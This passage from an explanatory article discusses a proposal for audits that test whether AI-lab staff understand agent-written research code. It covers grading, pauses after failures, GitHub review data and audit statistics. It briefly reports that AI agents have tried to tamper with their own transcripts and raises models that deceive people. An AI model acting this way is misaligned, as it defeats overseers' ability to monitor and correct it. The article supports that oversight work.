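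The team's organisation proposes who should attend, but the auditors can call in anyone else who played a material part. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

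Two invented cases, which Bodkin and colleagues generated with Claude Fable and edited, show how the grading works. In one, a team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically sends the best to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead describes the design well and says the program leaves out any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where the code does this, but the program keeps those runs and fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed ones. If three completed runs had safety scores of 70, 80 and 90, a run that stopped before its safety test would get 80. Nobody in the room knows whether the program has ever sent other teams a model from such a run, so the team fails.

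In the other case, an engineer saw a test score swing by six points, ran the test again and reported the second result. The engineer doesn't know what caused the swing and can't justify discarding the first run. The team still passes the comprehension audit, with recommendations, because the engineer knows what happened and can reason about the mistake. So the audit can't replace checking whether the research is right.

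### Grades, appeals and the pause

The three grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. A pass means somebody could answer adequately on every important aspect. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps caused by recent departures, and sets a deadline for fixing them. A single critical gap, or a pattern of smaller ones in an important area, means a fail.

The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to an audit review board. The board could be a regulator if the law requires the audits, and otherwise an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. It may order a new audit, but it should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team extra time to study. The restrictions stay in force while the board decides.

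After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses the internal and external release of every system that depends on it. A senior executive becomes responsible for fixing the problem by a set date. The restrictions end once the auditors verify that the team understands its work.

Repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, bring heavier consequences. The responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. If the failures are widespread, it must also revise its safety framework. Individuals should face no discipline or bad performance reviews, since people who fear for their jobs are more likely to hide what they don't know.

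This proposal has all five parts of a usable trigger, and it works without agreement on how dangerous a given model is. A company whose staff keep up with their agents can work as fast as it likes. But the scope of a pause could cause disputes. If a team fails on a data-loading program that every training run uses, the rule could halt nearly all of the company's research, and managers would have a strong reason to argue that little depends on the program. Auditors would need the lineage records to determine what does.

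### Fewer comments on each line of code

Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

Their own evidence comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They studied 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organisations that do AI research and development, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Programmers propose changes to a project, and colleagues can review and comment on them before someone merges them. The researchers looked separately at "fleet" accounts, which merged at least 300 changes in one quarter.

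| Kind of change | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI use | 77 percent | 79 percent | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Signs of AI use | None detected | 71 percent | None detected | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | About 50 percent | 20 percent | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The comment rates cover only changes that a person reviewed. By June 2026, they had fallen to 46 percent of the early-2024 rate for changes with no sign of AI and to 36 percent for changes with signs of AI. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor went from submitting about 6,300 lines of code a quarter to about 17,700.

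Much of the decline in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. Based on the published counts, the average reviewed change with no sign of AI grew from 371 lines in March 2024 to 603 in June 2026, while comments per change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10.

The drop for fleet accounts also looks smaller in projects that were active throughout the study. People still reviewed 44 percent of the accounts' changes in those projects in June 2026, so most of the overall fall to 20 percent reflects a change in the mix of projects.

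The decline is real, but it is indirect evidence about how well reviewers understand the code. A reviewer can understand code without commenting on it, and some of the extra lines may be in files that a program generated. The study also can't isolate the effect of AI, because many AI tools leave no trace and comments fell on both kinds of change. Frontier developers may differ from open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using such figures to decide where to look, and using the examination to reach a verdict.

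### How many audits are enough

If 10 percent of contributions would fail an audit, 20 random audits have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one failure, and 29 have a 95 percent chance. Because the heavier consequences depend on repeated failures, the chance of finding two matters as well:

| Share that would fail | 20 audits find at least one | 29 audits find at least one | 20 audits find at least two |
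|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 33 percent | 44 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 95 percent | 61 percent |
| 25 percent | Over 99 percent | Over 99 percent | 98 percent |

Suppose a company agreed to suspend any unit that failed at least two of 20 audits. The rule would nearly always catch a unit that didn't understand a quarter of its work, and would catch one that didn't understand a tenth about three times in five. It would also suspend a unit with a failure rate of only 2 percent about once every sixteen rounds. Bodkin and colleagues leave the exact numbers to each company's safety framework, where an overseer should check them.

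These audits are much better at detecting a widespread problem than at measuring it. If one contribution out of 20 fails, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 0.1 to 25 percent.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure, but coaching could help teams hide failures. If three in ten of the teams that should fail pass by bluffing, auditors would see a failure rate of 7 percent when the true rate is 10 percent. Twenty audits would then have a 77 percent chance of finding at least one failure, and the company would need 42 audits instead of 29 to raise that chance to 95 percent.

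### Cost, coaching and the limits of understanding

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take two auditors three months. The auditors would spend about 1,000 hours on it, or 45 per audit, and the company's staff about 150, or seven per audit, not counting the time needed to set up access and train the auditors. Even if each auditor earned $1 million a year, their pay for the trial would total about $500,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Finding two experts in frontier training for each company would be harder, because qualified evaluators are already scarce.

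The pauses could burden a company far more than the audits. A company that expects a failed audit to delay a major model will coach its staff for the auditors' questions, even if no individual risks punishment. Short notice and follow-up questions make coaching less effective. In the case of the early-stopped run, the lead couldn't defend a prepared account of the design when asked a second question. But a team can also ask an AI system to write convincing notes at the time of the work, and auditors might mistake these for evidence that somebody understood it. Auditors would need to test people on the notes as well as read them.

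Nobody fully understands deep learning, the method behind these models. Everyone would fail an examination that required staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, so Bodkin and colleagues exempt root causes. The exemption makes the audit workable but leaves out some of the most dangerous questions. A team could explain every line of its code, pass the audit, and still have trained a model that deceives people for reasons nobody can identify. Nuclear operators also have to prove their knowledge, but they work with systems whose principles are well established.

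Bodkin and colleagues would require that people understand the research until a developer can make a strong case that it is safe without this. Some people would object that AI systems may soon review research better than people can, in which case the requirement would slow useful work without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate, and that people need to understand the code of the monitoring systems too. Keeping the requirement seems right for now, given that OpenAI's agents have already tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

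No frontier developer has tried comprehension audits. In the proposed trial, failing an audit would not force the company to stop anything. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately to see whether they agreed at least 90 percent of the time. Agreement would show that the grading is consistent, but not that it measures understanding. Bodkin and colleagues admit that if the trial found few problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the test was too weak.

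A control group would help with this. The company could send some researchers to be examined on a colleague's work after a day of cramming, without telling the auditors which teams had done the work themselves. If the auditors passed most of the researchers who had crammed, the test would be too easy for a pass to be meaningful. If they failed most of them and passed the real teams, the company would have much better grounds for making the audits binding. It could then write the audits into its published safety framework, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty if it continued despite a failed audit.
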